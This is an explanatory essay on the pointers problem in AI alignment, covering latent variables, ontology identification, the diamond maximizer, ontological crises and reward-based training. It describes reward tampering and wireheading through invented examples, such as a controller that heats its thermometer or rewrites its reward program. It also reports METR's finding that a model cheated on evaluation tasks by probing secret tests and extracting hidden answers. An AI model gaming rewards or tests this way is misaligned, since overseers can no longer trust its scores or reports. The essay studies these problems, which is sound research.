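# The Pointers Problem in AI Alignment: Whether Proposed Solutions Share One Unsolved Step

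## World models, latent variables and the pointers problem

The pointers problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. People want things like a healthy family or a diamond that stays in its vault, and they think of these things in human concepts. An AI predicts the world with its own internal machinery, which may not contain those concepts, or may contain them in a form that nobody knows how to find. To get an AI to look after a person's health, someone therefore has to specify what "health" refers to, either in the world or inside the AI. Much later discussion starts from John Wentworth's statement of the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

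### World models, latents and ontologies

A world model is the internal model a person or AI uses to predict what will happen. Someone uses a world model when she hears a key in the front door and expects her flatmate to walk in a few seconds later. She has heard only a noise, and she infers from her model of the household who is making it.

Until the door opens, the flatmate is a latent variable, a quantity in a world model that the model's owner infers and does not directly observe. The flatmate's mood is latent too, and stays latent after the door opens, because only the face is visible. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth's later work, extends the idea to a ball in plain view, which counts as latent because the brain receives only light and pressure on the skin and assembles one object from them. By that standard, nearly everything people talk about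 is latent, including trees, cars and other people.

People posit latents to explain why observations go together. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) describe how early twentieth-century biologists noticed that certain species shared long lists of traits and inferred a hidden cause, common ancestry. But a model without the latent can sometimes predict just as well. Suppose two people watch many rolls of a loaded die. One keeps track of a quantity she calls the bias and revises it after every roll. The other has no such quantity, only a complicated set of correlations between rolls. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two will make the same predictions. But if the first person wants the die to be fair, nothing in the second person's model directly corresponds to what she wants. Wentworth and Lorell add that in practice minds mostly do seem to settle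 on similar latents, and their research is largely about when and why this happens.

The two dice-watchers differ in ontology, the set of objects, properties and categories a world model uses to describe the world. A medieval physician's ontology contained four humors, while a modern doctor's contains bacteria and hormones. A patient who still thinks in humors might ask the modern doctor which one she has too much of. The doctor can answer as truthfully as her terms allow, or he can steer the question toward something that exists. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) describes conversations like this, where the things a person cares about correspond to objects quite unlike the ones in her model.

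### A person as a Bayesian agent

To make the problem precise, Wentworth replaced the human being with a simplified stand-in, a Bayesian agent. Such an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them by the rules of probability when observations come in, and chooses its actions to maximize expected utility:

E[u(X)]

Here X stands for all the variables in the agent's world model, which a causal diagram links with arrows from causes to effects. The utility function u gives each complete setting of those variables a number that measures how good the agent considers that world. E averages over everything the agent doesn't know, weighted by probability.

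Most of the variables in X are latent. The agent observes a few of them, those corresponding to light on the retina and vibration in the ear, and infers the rest. So u is mostly a function of things that the agent never observes. This differs from the usual picture of utility as a score that one reads off afterwards. Wentworth gives the example of a person who went missing ten years ago. One may prefer that he has lived happily since, and never find out whether he has. In a later commentary on the essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave one's name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left the name off, the customer would have been cheated and might never know it.

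The agent never computes some of the variables. An agent that is part of the world can't hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to be at least as large as the world. Wentworth's solution borrows from programming. A few lines of code can define an endless series of factorials by defining the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1. With a technique called lazy evaluation, the computer calculates only the values requested. A person's world model might work similarly, as a compact set of rules for filling in whatever details a question requires.

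The same trick makes choices easier to compute. Suppose utility is a sum over many variables, u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, and a decision affects only X₃. Then the agent only needs to compare f(X₃) under each option. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a full calculation of expected utility for a choice between two lunch dishes would have to include a father's collection of old milk bottles and everything else the diner cares about. The diner can leave out whatever the choice of dish doesn't affect. In this way a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai she has never heard of without ever estimating it.

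Real people are not Bayesian agents, and nobody in this discussion thinks they are. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* makes the weaker claim that a probabilistic model often approximates the behavior a brain produces, however the brain works, and should do so better for minds that have been under more pressure to predict accurately. Wentworth conceded that his definitions hold only inside one particular model. This matters little for the pointers problem, because the argument requires only that people care about things they infer, which is hard to deny.

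### What people value, and whether it exists

Two intuitions about values conflict in this model. One is that people value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it. A woman who wants her husband to be happy would not be satisfied if he only looked happy to her, and she would not want an AI to make him look happy when he isn't.

In Wentworth's main illustration, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from different possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that rarely makes the news. The AI doesn't yet know that this matters to her, so it has no reason to choose pictures that reveal it, and she ranks the world as high as an otherwise identical one without the killing. In a few other worlds she does notice mass graves, probably because one of the pictures shows a news broadcast, and she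 ranks those worlds low. The AI now has data in which graves on television lower a world's rank and unreported graves don't, so it may well conclude that she minds the news coverage rather than the killing.

In terms of the formula, the AI has learned E[u(X) | pictures], her estimate of how good a world is once she has seen the pictures, but she cares about u(X) itself. A search for worlds with a high estimate will find some good worlds, but also worlds whose pictures leave out the bad parts. More pictures would help only up to a point, because no person could take in enough of them to cover a world, and some of what she values differs between situations that look exactly alike, as when a smile is really a grimace.

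Wentworth noticed that explaining this example as deception or poor data assumes that u(X) has a real value, which her estimate gets wrong.

The other intuition makes that assumption doubtful. The inputs to a person's values are high-level objects such as people and trees, as her own model represents them. They can't be complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. And some of the objects in a person's model may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI that serves her should do. Wentworth concluded that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

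The example confused some readers because, if there are no ghosts, there seems to be nothing to worry about. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, tried to fix it by imagining a society in which nearly everyone acts to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives by what the ghosts want. An AI could still handle this case if it knew how a member of that society would revise her values on learning that there are no ghosts. So Demski added that she does not trust her own revision. She might drop the ghosts and keep the morality; drop everything she used to justify by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing; or try to sort out which values the ghost stories had distorted. She can't tell in advance which would be right, and would want help thinking it through.

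A commenter under Demski's post argued that most of a person's motives don't depend on any single variable of this sort, and that someone who stops believing in ghosts will go on protecting her family. That seems a fair answer for ghosts, but it is less reassuring for depression, a more ordinary example that Demski also used. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden thing that causes many symptoms, while many psychologists regard it as a cluster of phenomena that reinforce one another. Demski asks the reader to imagine humans who can't grasp the detailed picture but want to be rid of depression, and an AI that grasps all the details but has no variable for depression. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI's world model has no variable that matches a human concept, or only a rough match. The people's wish is sensible, and the AI knows more than they do about everything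 that bears on it, but no variable in its model corresponds to what they want removed. Demski warns against one easy way out, in which the AI adopts the goal of convincing people that it has cured depression.

### The definition and the dilemma

Wentworth defines the pointers problem as determining which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in the agent's world model. The problem also includes defining "correspond" precisely enough for a designer to turn the correspondence into an AI's objective.

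The phrase "functions of variables" allows for matches that are not one to one. A traffic simulation that tracks every car separately has no variable called "traffic jam", but the speeds and spacing of the cars on a stretch of road determine whether there is one. The words "if any" allow for concepts that match nothing, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines. Wentworth did not think that most concepts are like that. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. He expected that even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. A solution would therefore have to determine whether a concept corresponds to anything and, if so, to what.

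In programming, a pointer is a variable that holds the address of something stored elsewhere. The pointers problem gets its name from how people experience their own concepts, which seem to refer directly to things in the world. A woman's concept of her sister, for example, feels to her like it leads straight to a real person rather than like a variable in a model. In alignment, a pointer is whatever makes an AI's objective or report refer to one particular thing, as distinct from a description or measurement of that thing. Wentworth stressed that the conceptual difficulty lies more in the pointing than in anything special about values. A designer who only wanted an AI to protect trees would still have to say what in the AI's world model counts as a tree. Ontology identification is the part of the problem that involves finding where a human concept lies in an AI's world model.

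Wentworth argued that without some answer, it is not even clear what it would mean for an AI to learn a person's values. He compared this to an AI that is supposed to learn to imitate grep, a program that searches text for patterns, but cannot receive text. Practice would not help, because the function it should learn takes inputs it does not have.

The result is a dilemma for any AI that is trying to help:

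- If the AI plans with the human's world model, the utility function has all its inputs, but the AI takes over the model's mistakes and predicts badly. Genetic engineering might not have fitted into the world model of a premodern thinker at all, so an AI confined to that model could hardly foresee what it would do.
- If the AI plans with a better model of its own, it predicts well, but the variables on which the human's utility depends may not be defined there.

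A more accurate AI does not escape. The misfit comes from the human's model, and designers don't get to choose that.

In a review of Wentworth's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy noted that the problem closely resembles one Peter de Blanc had already described. She also thought that the dilemma rests partly on the assumption that a human has a fixed world model. People learn, so in her view what Wentworth calls the model is better seen as a starting point that leaves many hypotheses open. In her formal sketch, the agent begins with a coarse model whose states include whatever its values mention, and a reward function r scores those states. Each hypothesis the agent entertains is a more detailed model with an interpretation map ι from its own states to the coarse ones, so the reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). Because every hypothesis includes such a map, the agent can change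 its beliefs about physics and still know what it wants.

This softens the dilemma, at least for values whose categories survive. But the coarse model never changes, so the agent has to fit every possible world to it and can't consider worlds that are incompatible with the coarse categories. Kosoy also left open what such an agent can learn when observations can't distinguish two hypotheses, such as two that agree about everything visible but disagree about who is happy. This is close to the problem Wentworth started with. She treated the transfer of the utility function from the human to the AI as a further question. She suggested that the AI should take over the human's prior beliefs along with the utility function, and do better than the human because it has more computing power and other ways to observe and act.

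### What a reduction claims

A reduction is a claim that solving one subproblem would solve, or nearly solve, a whole problem. A cook who has a Japanese recipe but can't read Japanese may reduce the task to translation, assuming that the rest is ordinary cooking. She is wrong if the recipe needs a fish that nobody nearby sells. Reductions of alignment have the same form. Someone argues, for example, that if an AI would honestly report what it knows, or would sincerely try to do what its principal (the person or group whose wishes it should follow) wants, then what remains is manageable. If several such proposals need the same unsolved step, they are less independent than they look. One solution would help all of them, but a field that had divided its effort among them could also see them all stall at that step. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, an outline of the research program that grew out of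 Wentworth's work, applies this reasoning by giving priority to bottlenecks that a broad range of plans would run into. In 2020 Wentworth already believed that he had found the main one, the pointers problem. He thought it stood in the way of both abstract, theoretical approaches and those that build on ordinary machine learning, with the exception of AI that purely imitates humans.

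## The diamond maximizer and ontology identification

An older problem, built around a very simple value, illustrates Wentworth's point that the difficulty lies in the pointing rather than in the values. In *Diamond maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), one of the founders of alignment research, asked for a program that, given an impossibly large computer, would turn as much of the universe as it could into diamond. He posted the problem on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

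Yudkowsky chose diamond as the goal because it can be defined in a few lines, not because anyone wants a universe full of it. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. A history of the universe is scored by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. This goal rules out disagreement about what is good as an explanation for failure, and assuming unlimited computing power rules out slow hardware. Even so, Yudkowsky knew of no program that would work. He observed that people who can't specify an agent that makes diamond with unlimited computing power are in no position to specify one that produces good outcomes with limited computing power.

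He also described an easier version. A real computer is part of the universe it is converting, so the agent would have to reason about its own hardware, build successors that it could trust, and deal with other agents able to predict it. In the easier version the agent runs on a computer outside ordinary physics, in a world without other agents like it. Yudkowsky thought that the main difficulty left over is ontology identification. (A diamond turns up again in a later puzzle about a vault, where the AI has to report on the diamond rather than make one.)

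### Unknown representation and unknown substrate

The companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensory inputs and rewards from its actions, and gives more weight to simple programs and to those that have predicted well. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward.

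Suppose a designer wants AIXI to maximize diamond instead of reward. AIXI models its environment with programs that predict its input, here the bits from a webcam. The designer knows what a program's output means, but the computation that produces it is unlabeled. A program that predicts the webcam perfectly may contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the room, diamonds included, but no general rule exists for finding them there. This is the obstacle of unknown representation. Rewarding the agent for webcam pictures of diamonds doesn't get around it, because the agent can take control of the camera and show itself such pictures.

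So the designer might restrict the agent to world models that she can read. In the article's example, she knows about atoms but lives before the discovery of nuclear physics. Every hypothesis describes a universe of classical atoms in one fixed format, which represents a carbon atom by the type number 6 and a list of the atoms it bonds to. A carbon atom counts as diamond if its list contains exactly four carbon atoms, so a short piece of code can count the diamond in any future the agent considers. The article calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

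Then the agent runs experiments whose results make sense only if atoms have nuclei and matter obeys quantum mechanics. Ideally, it would conclude that "carbon" had always meant "nucleus with six protons" and continue maximizing diamond. But AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. The simplest classical universe that reproduces the data contains a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent comes to believe in that computer and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the classical world outside the simulation. It is not obvious what it would do as a result. This obstacle, in which the designer was wrong or ignorant about what diamonds are ultimately made of, is called unknown substrate. To overcome it, the agent would have to transfer its old goal to the new objects, a step called utility rebinding,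 and the article had no candidate formula for this.

Letting the agent believe in nuclei would not be enough. If its goal gives the same score to every universe without type-6 objects, it will have no preference about what happens in those universes and will act only on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon exists. A designer today could write her definition in terms of protons, and it might hold up, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be a more fundamental level beneath them.

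Rebinding also takes judgment. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than the common form of carbon but makes the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, because he knew about neutrons and allowed any number of them. The pre-nuclear definition doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts, and no experiment could settle the question. The article compares this with chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily decide what to treat as a person. Once she learns that minds consist of parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language, she has to decide how much to care about them. A rule that rebinds "person" to arrangements of brain regions settles this without her judgment, perhaps without anyone noticing.

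The trouble would probably start long before the agent discovered anything new about the physics of diamond, though such discoveries make vivid examples. An agent with limited computing power would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It would revise the model whenever it found a more efficient way to store information, and these revisions would likely change how it represents diamond.

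The article sketches several possible approaches. The designer could limit hypotheses to a rich language of objects, causes and categories, and hope that the best model of the world in that language has diamond as one of its categories. A program could then search the model for things that fit a description of carbon, and search again each time the model is revised. Or the agent could look for whatever causes the pictures that people label as diamonds. In doubtful cases it could ask its programmers, provided that it can still identify them. It could not do so if its only definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields.

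A commenter under the article argued that the whole problem is an artifact of the example. According to the commenter, diamond is such a simple goal that it tempts people to write a world model by hand, which everyone agrees is a dead end for the goals that matter. The commenter added that an agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to can use the same mechanism to learn what it refers to under new physics, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised much the same objection. This is a good argument against worrying about AIXI-atomic, and engineers don't hand-code the world models of modern AI systems. It is weaker against the problem of unknown representation, because learned models typically come without labels. The commenter did grant that getting agents to care about things in the outside world seems to be a real problem.

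### De Blanc's map from new states to old

AIXI-atomic can't replace its initial ontology. Peter de Blanc (2011) had already considered an agent that can, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Its programmers give it a model they understand and a utility function over that model's states. When the agent later finds a better model that doesn't contain those states, it has to translate its goal before it can plan. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. He noted that an agent with a goal defined purely over its own sensory inputs would never have one, but he rejected that approach because the inputs are only a proxy for the changes its builders want in the world.

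He worked with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

The agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that it can score a new state s by looking up the old utility, U(φ(s)). De Blanc let φ return probabilities. If a new state is half like one old state and half like another, its utility is the average of theirs. To find φ he also looked for a map in the other direction, which he wrote φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and chose the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

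Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Read from right to left, the first term translates a new state into the old model, applies the old model's prediction of the action's effect, and translates the prediction back. The term is small if the result agrees with the new model's direct prediction. The second term is the same test in the other direction, and the last two test whether translated states produce the right sensor readings.

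De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, stays put if it walks into an end, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

A simple search, which starts from random numbers and keeps any small change that lowers the sum, got stuck at several different answers. In the best of ten runs, new places 1, 2, 4 and 5 mapped to old places 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. The middle place mapped to old place 2 with probability 0.503 and to old place 3 with probability 0.496. The new utilities are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent walks to the right end, which is the desired result.

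De Blanc also checked how well places survive translation from one model to the other and back. Old place 2 returns as itself with probability 0.851. He called the round trips in both directions close to perfect, but the middle of the new corridor returns as itself with probability only 0.276. The example is also easy, because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so the sensor readings nearly determine the answer by themselves.

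De Blanc called the method ad hoc and listed cases it doesn't cover: new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and models with many states, for which the search takes too long. The formula also uses only the structure of the models, so if the old model treats two states exactly alike in how the agent reaches them, where they lead and what readings they produce, swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. This is true even if one state contains a happy person and the other a person pretending to be happy. The formula also returns the best available map, however bad, and must treat every new state as some old state or mixture of old states, even if nothing corresponds. Later work on natural latents looks instead for conditions that guarantee a translation.

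Thomas Colthurst (2013) objected to the method on other grounds. He thought the map should usually come with the new theory, since evidence strong enough to overturn a model tends to show how the old quantities relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on velocities and also gave the rule for combining them. His larger worry was that U(φ(s)) may not be what the agent's designer would want. Suppose the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and the agent prefers higher numbers but then discovers that there are 100 positions, ten to each old one. If φ sends positions 50 to 59 to old position 5, they all get the same utility, and the agent has no reason to move from 50 to 59.

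A reply under Colthurst's post pointed out that φ gives probabilities, so the utilities needn't rise in steps. The corridor example supports this a little, since if the four old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But this depends on the best φ happening to spread its probabilities in the right places. Colthurst wanted the agent to have explicit preferences about utility functions, for instance that they should be smooth, symmetrical and simple. He admitted that mathematics doesn't settle all of these preferences. If a robot that is cautious about losing one resource discovers a new one, its designer has to decide whether the caution should apply to that resource too.

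### Rescuing a utility function

Sometimes the old objects turn out not to exist, or not in the form people imagined. For such cases, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. In its example, people want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves, and physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. These people could mourn because the universe contains no heat, only particles bumping into each other. Under the proposed default, they would instead accept that the motion is the heat and go on preferring summer to winter.

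This is a claim about what people should do, and consistency alone won't establish it. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who now cares about particle motion can both be consistent. The argument is for people who haven't made up their minds. On this view, it would be strange to value nothing unless the basic parts of physics match the pictures in one's head. A person can also ask what she would have thought if she had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told her to be upset about it.

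The rule is harder to apply when people have built a theory on the mistake. Suppose they had come to believe that warmth is good because of a fluid called caloric, which doesn't exist. They could give up on warmth, or value the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. The most sensible option seems to be going back to the feelings they had before the theory and applying them to the facts. The article takes the same approach to a believer in divine commands who loses her faith, and Demski's ghost-worshippers could likewise go back to their feelings about their families and about honesty.

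Going back is not always possible, though. The article imagines aliens born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything, so the mistake is part of the feeling itself. The article also doesn't settle which human theories should survive. If an AI extrapolated only from people's basic emotions, it might lose the belief that all sapient beings have rights, which no baby is born with and which comes partly from religious premises that may be false. If it preserved every theory it could, it would preserve many cruel and incoherent ones. One suggestion is to let a single person look at the results and choose, but that gives an AI little procedure to follow. The rule also applies only once somebody has worked out that heat is particle motion, so it doesn't help anyone find heat in an unlabeled model.

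### A loose model that every hypothesis must fit

Kosoy's agent never enters an ontological crisis, because its reward is defined on a coarse model onto which every hypothesis must map. If the coarse model described the world precisely, the agent would be AIXI-atomic again, so Kosoy leaves it underspecified. For each state and action, it gives a set of permitted probability distributions over what happens next, where an ordinary model gives one. A detailed hypothesis qualifies if its starting state maps to the coarse starting state and all its predictions, after translation, fall within what the coarse model permits.

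De Blanc's corridor shows the difference. A coarse model might have three states, "left end", "between" and "right end", with the reward on the last. A step right from "between" may lead to "between" or to "right end", with any probabilities. Corridors with four, five or a hundred places all fit this model, because every inner place maps to "between". An agent that discovers a fifth place therefore doesn't need to translate its reward. If it starts between the ends, it can even consider that the corridor is a ring, where every place maps to "between" and gives no reward.

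The designer still has to guess how loose the model should be. If the model specifies that a step right from the right end leaves the agent at the right end, the agent can't consider a door in the end wall. Kosoy suggested that the model should avoid dogmatic assumptions about what the agent might observe. But a looser model allows more interpretation maps. If it permits everything, any map qualifies, including one that labels the left end "right end". Observations can't correct this, because two hypotheses with the same physics and different maps predict the same data. The agent's prior beliefs then have to favor the correct map, so the designer has to build knowledge of what counts as a diamond into those beliefs.

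*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a similar division for a human who judges an AI's behavior. It represents her ontology as a function λ that gives the extent to which each feature ω is present in a course of events ξ. A function R gives how much she likes each feature, and the value of ξ is G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω)·R(ω), summed over the features. Much as in Kosoy's construction, her likes stay the same while the map from events to features varies.

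Kosoy had examined the problems caused by ambiguous hypotheses in an earlier essay, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In its simplest example, an agent must choose between two actions under two hypotheses that predict the same observations, but a different action is always best under each. No experiment can distinguish the hypotheses, so the agent can never learn to do well, even though none of its actions are irreversible.

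Her remedy there was to attach rewards only to differences that the agent could in principle detect. Such a reward is defined in every ontology, because it depends on what would happen if the agent ran certain experiments, not on the labels in any one model. She proved that for each reward of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. The experiment may do damage, as in one of her examples, where an agent makes paperclips inside a box and can check on them only by opening a shutter, which ruins them. She doubted that de Blanc's translation would produce rewards of this kind. If a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward has to be the average of theirs, and she saw no reason why his map should preserve that relation.

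The restriction rules out caring about a being whose existence makes no observable difference, which few people would mind. It also causes a problem when the agent itself could be destroyed. A bodyguard robot should sometimes step in front of a bullet to save the person it protects. If the robot's observations after its destruction are the same whether or not that person survives, the reward is also the same, and the robot has no reason to prefer that the person survive.

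## Rewarding what sensors show or what people approve

Engineers usually avoid looking for diamonds, or anything else, inside a world model. Instead, they pick something that a sensor can register or a person can rate, and train the AI to score well on it. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent receives a number called a reward after it acts, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal for agents that each optimize one measured signal, such as speed, accuracy or energy consumption. The proposal's writers think that optimizing even one signal well may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence.

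The argument against relying on such signals has five premises:

1. People want the world to be in certain states, and most of those states are latent.
2. A reward can depend only on what reaches the device or person that issues it, such as a temperature reading or a judge's impression.
3. Different states of the world can produce the same reading or impression.
4. An agent with enough options will have some that produce the right reading without the right state, and some of these will be easier or more reliable than doing the job.
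5. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to score highest will take them.

If this is right, such an agent's objective has to score the state itself. Someone then has to work out what that state corresponds to in the agent's model, which is the pointers problem again.

### A boiler and a thermometer

In an invented example, a controller must keep a room warm, but the boiler has broken down. If the controller repairs the boiler, the room and its thermometer will both be warm with probability 0.9 and both be cold with probability 0.1. If it holds a flame to the thermometer instead, the thermometer will certainly read warm, but the room will be warm only with probability 0.1, perhaps because the sun comes out.

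If the objective gives 1 for a warm reading and 0 for a cold one, the repair has an expected score of 0.9 and the flame scores 1, so the controller uses the flame. If the objective rewards a warm room instead, the repair still scores 0.9 but the flame scores 0.1, so the controller repairs the boiler. Its beliefs are the same in both cases, so a controller that uses the flame may still predict that the room is probably cold.

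A human judge in another building, who sees only the reading, could replace the automatic reward. If she approves whenever the reading is warm, nothing changes. She might instead suspect that the controller is as likely to use a flame as to repair the boiler. A warm reading then makes her about 53% confident that the room is warm (0.5/0.95), and a cold one makes her certain that it isn't. If her approval equals her confidence, the flame scores 0.53 and the repair scores 0.9 × 0.53, or about 0.47. Her suspicion lowers both scores, but the flame still scores higher. The same is true for any judge who sees only the reading and prefers a warm one, because the flame makes a warm reading more likely.

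The controller may also be unsure that the flame works. If it assigns this a probability of p, the flame is worth p, and the repair is better until p passes 0.9. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes an argument by Ring and Orseau that this protection won't last. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that exploration can make an agent arbitrarily certain that such a box exists.

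*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives similar cases. In one, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another, an agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees sticks pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, much as a diamond maximizer rewarded for webcam pictures would.

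### When the agent takes over its own reward

The flame corrupts the information that goes into the reward. An agent could also interfere with the reward itself, which is known as wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains through a wire. Suppose the controller can also rewrite the program that calculates its reward. If it makes the program always output 10, it gets that reward while the room and the thermometer both stay cold.

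| Option (invented example) | Chance the room is warm | Chance the thermometer reads warm | Expected reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the boiler | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hold a flame to the thermometer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the reward program | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that predicts its future reward and tries to maximize it will rewrite the program. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because it has a neat solution. The agent uses the current program to score the outcomes it predicts, instead of predicting what the program will output. The current program gives 0 to a future with a cold thermometer, whatever a rewritten version would output, so the agent has no reason to rewrite it.

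But the present program still pays for a warm reading, so the controller goes back to the flame. To get it to repair the boiler, the program has to score the room. Hibbard proposed a utility function that does this. The agent first learns a model q of its environment, and then scores a history h of its actions and observations as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's hidden states. If the only hidden state that matters is whether the room is warm, u(h) is just the probability that it is warm, and the controller chooses the repair. Hibbard's inspiration was his dogs. They were out of his sight, but he inferred that they were resting in the kitchen, and their happiness mattered to him whether or not he could see them. He supported the proposal with two small worked examples, not a general proof.

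For u(h, z) to work, someone must know which part of z represents the warmth of the room. Hibbard recognized this difficulty. The agent learns its model only after the designer has written the utility function, so the designer must supply specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or tables of numbers, and the agent searches its model for matching structures. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard expected the method to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of things exist, but the diamond maximizer gives reason to doubt that matches are easy to find.

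A reward program that reads an agent's beliefs correctly can also stop doing so after the agent is retrained. Everitt and colleagues considered rewards calculated directly from the agent's beliefs. In their example, one version of an agent encodes 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the boiler controller's reward program reads the first number as the probability that the room is warm. After retraining, the repair would score 0.1 and the flame 0.9, although neither the room nor the controller's beliefs about it had changed. Everitt and colleagues concluded that belief-based rewards prevent tampering with inputs only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly. The beliefs must also contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict readings encourages it to track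 the room's warmth only if some possible future reading would reveal it.

Demski considered finding the right variable by training on examples. The AI first learns a world model by predicting its observations, then learns from labeled examples which states of the model count as building a bridge. This is better than training on camera images because the AI should reject even a new trick, such as playing a video of a bridge to its own camera, since its model contains no bridge. It can also relearn the category from the old examples whenever its model changes. However, people supplied the labels, so "situations that people labeled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples can't help, because people would have to label those too. Demski suggested asking people to classify imaginary cases set in worlds where nobody labels anything, but the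 AI would then have to explain its model in terms they understand.

### A measured gap between score and task

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found a gap between score and task when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on the software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

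METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. Its test suite has few long tasks. METR estimates that 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and The Decoder counted only five that take sixteen hours or more. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, but METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

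The case supports the premise that capable agents find ways to get the right reading without the right state, since GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed the tests on real software problems without solving the task. It doesn't show that the model was trying to maximize a score. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure how much the score exaggerates the model's ability, because the lower figure counts every task on which the model cheated as a failure, even if the model could have done it honestly. METR could also correct only for the cheating it detected.

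### Whether reward points at anything

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky made a much broader claim, that there is no known way to use loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces), sensory inputs or rewards to make an AI's goals point at particular things in its environment. He thought that these tools, by design, can at best align an AI with simple functions of its inputs. For example, nobody knows a function of webcam input that guarantees people are safe in every world where the webcam shows the right picture. Yudkowsky regarded this as a fact about the world that holds for any AI. Human ratings have the same problem because raters make systematic errors, and an AI that predicted their ratings perfectly would have learned those errors too. He allowed that a system might come to care about its environment by accident, as humans partly have.

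The best reply is that a reward changes the agent during training, by strengthening whatever in the agent led to the rewarded action, and doesn't describe what the agent will want. A controller that has only earned rewards by repairing boilers might come to care about warm rooms, or just form a habit of repairing boilers, without thinking about readings or rewards at all. People have reward systems in their brains too, and many care more about their children than about stimulating those systems. Arguably, nobody knows how to make a trained AI care specifically about its sense data either, so Yudkowsky's description of what current methods can do may be too generous as well as too pessimistic.

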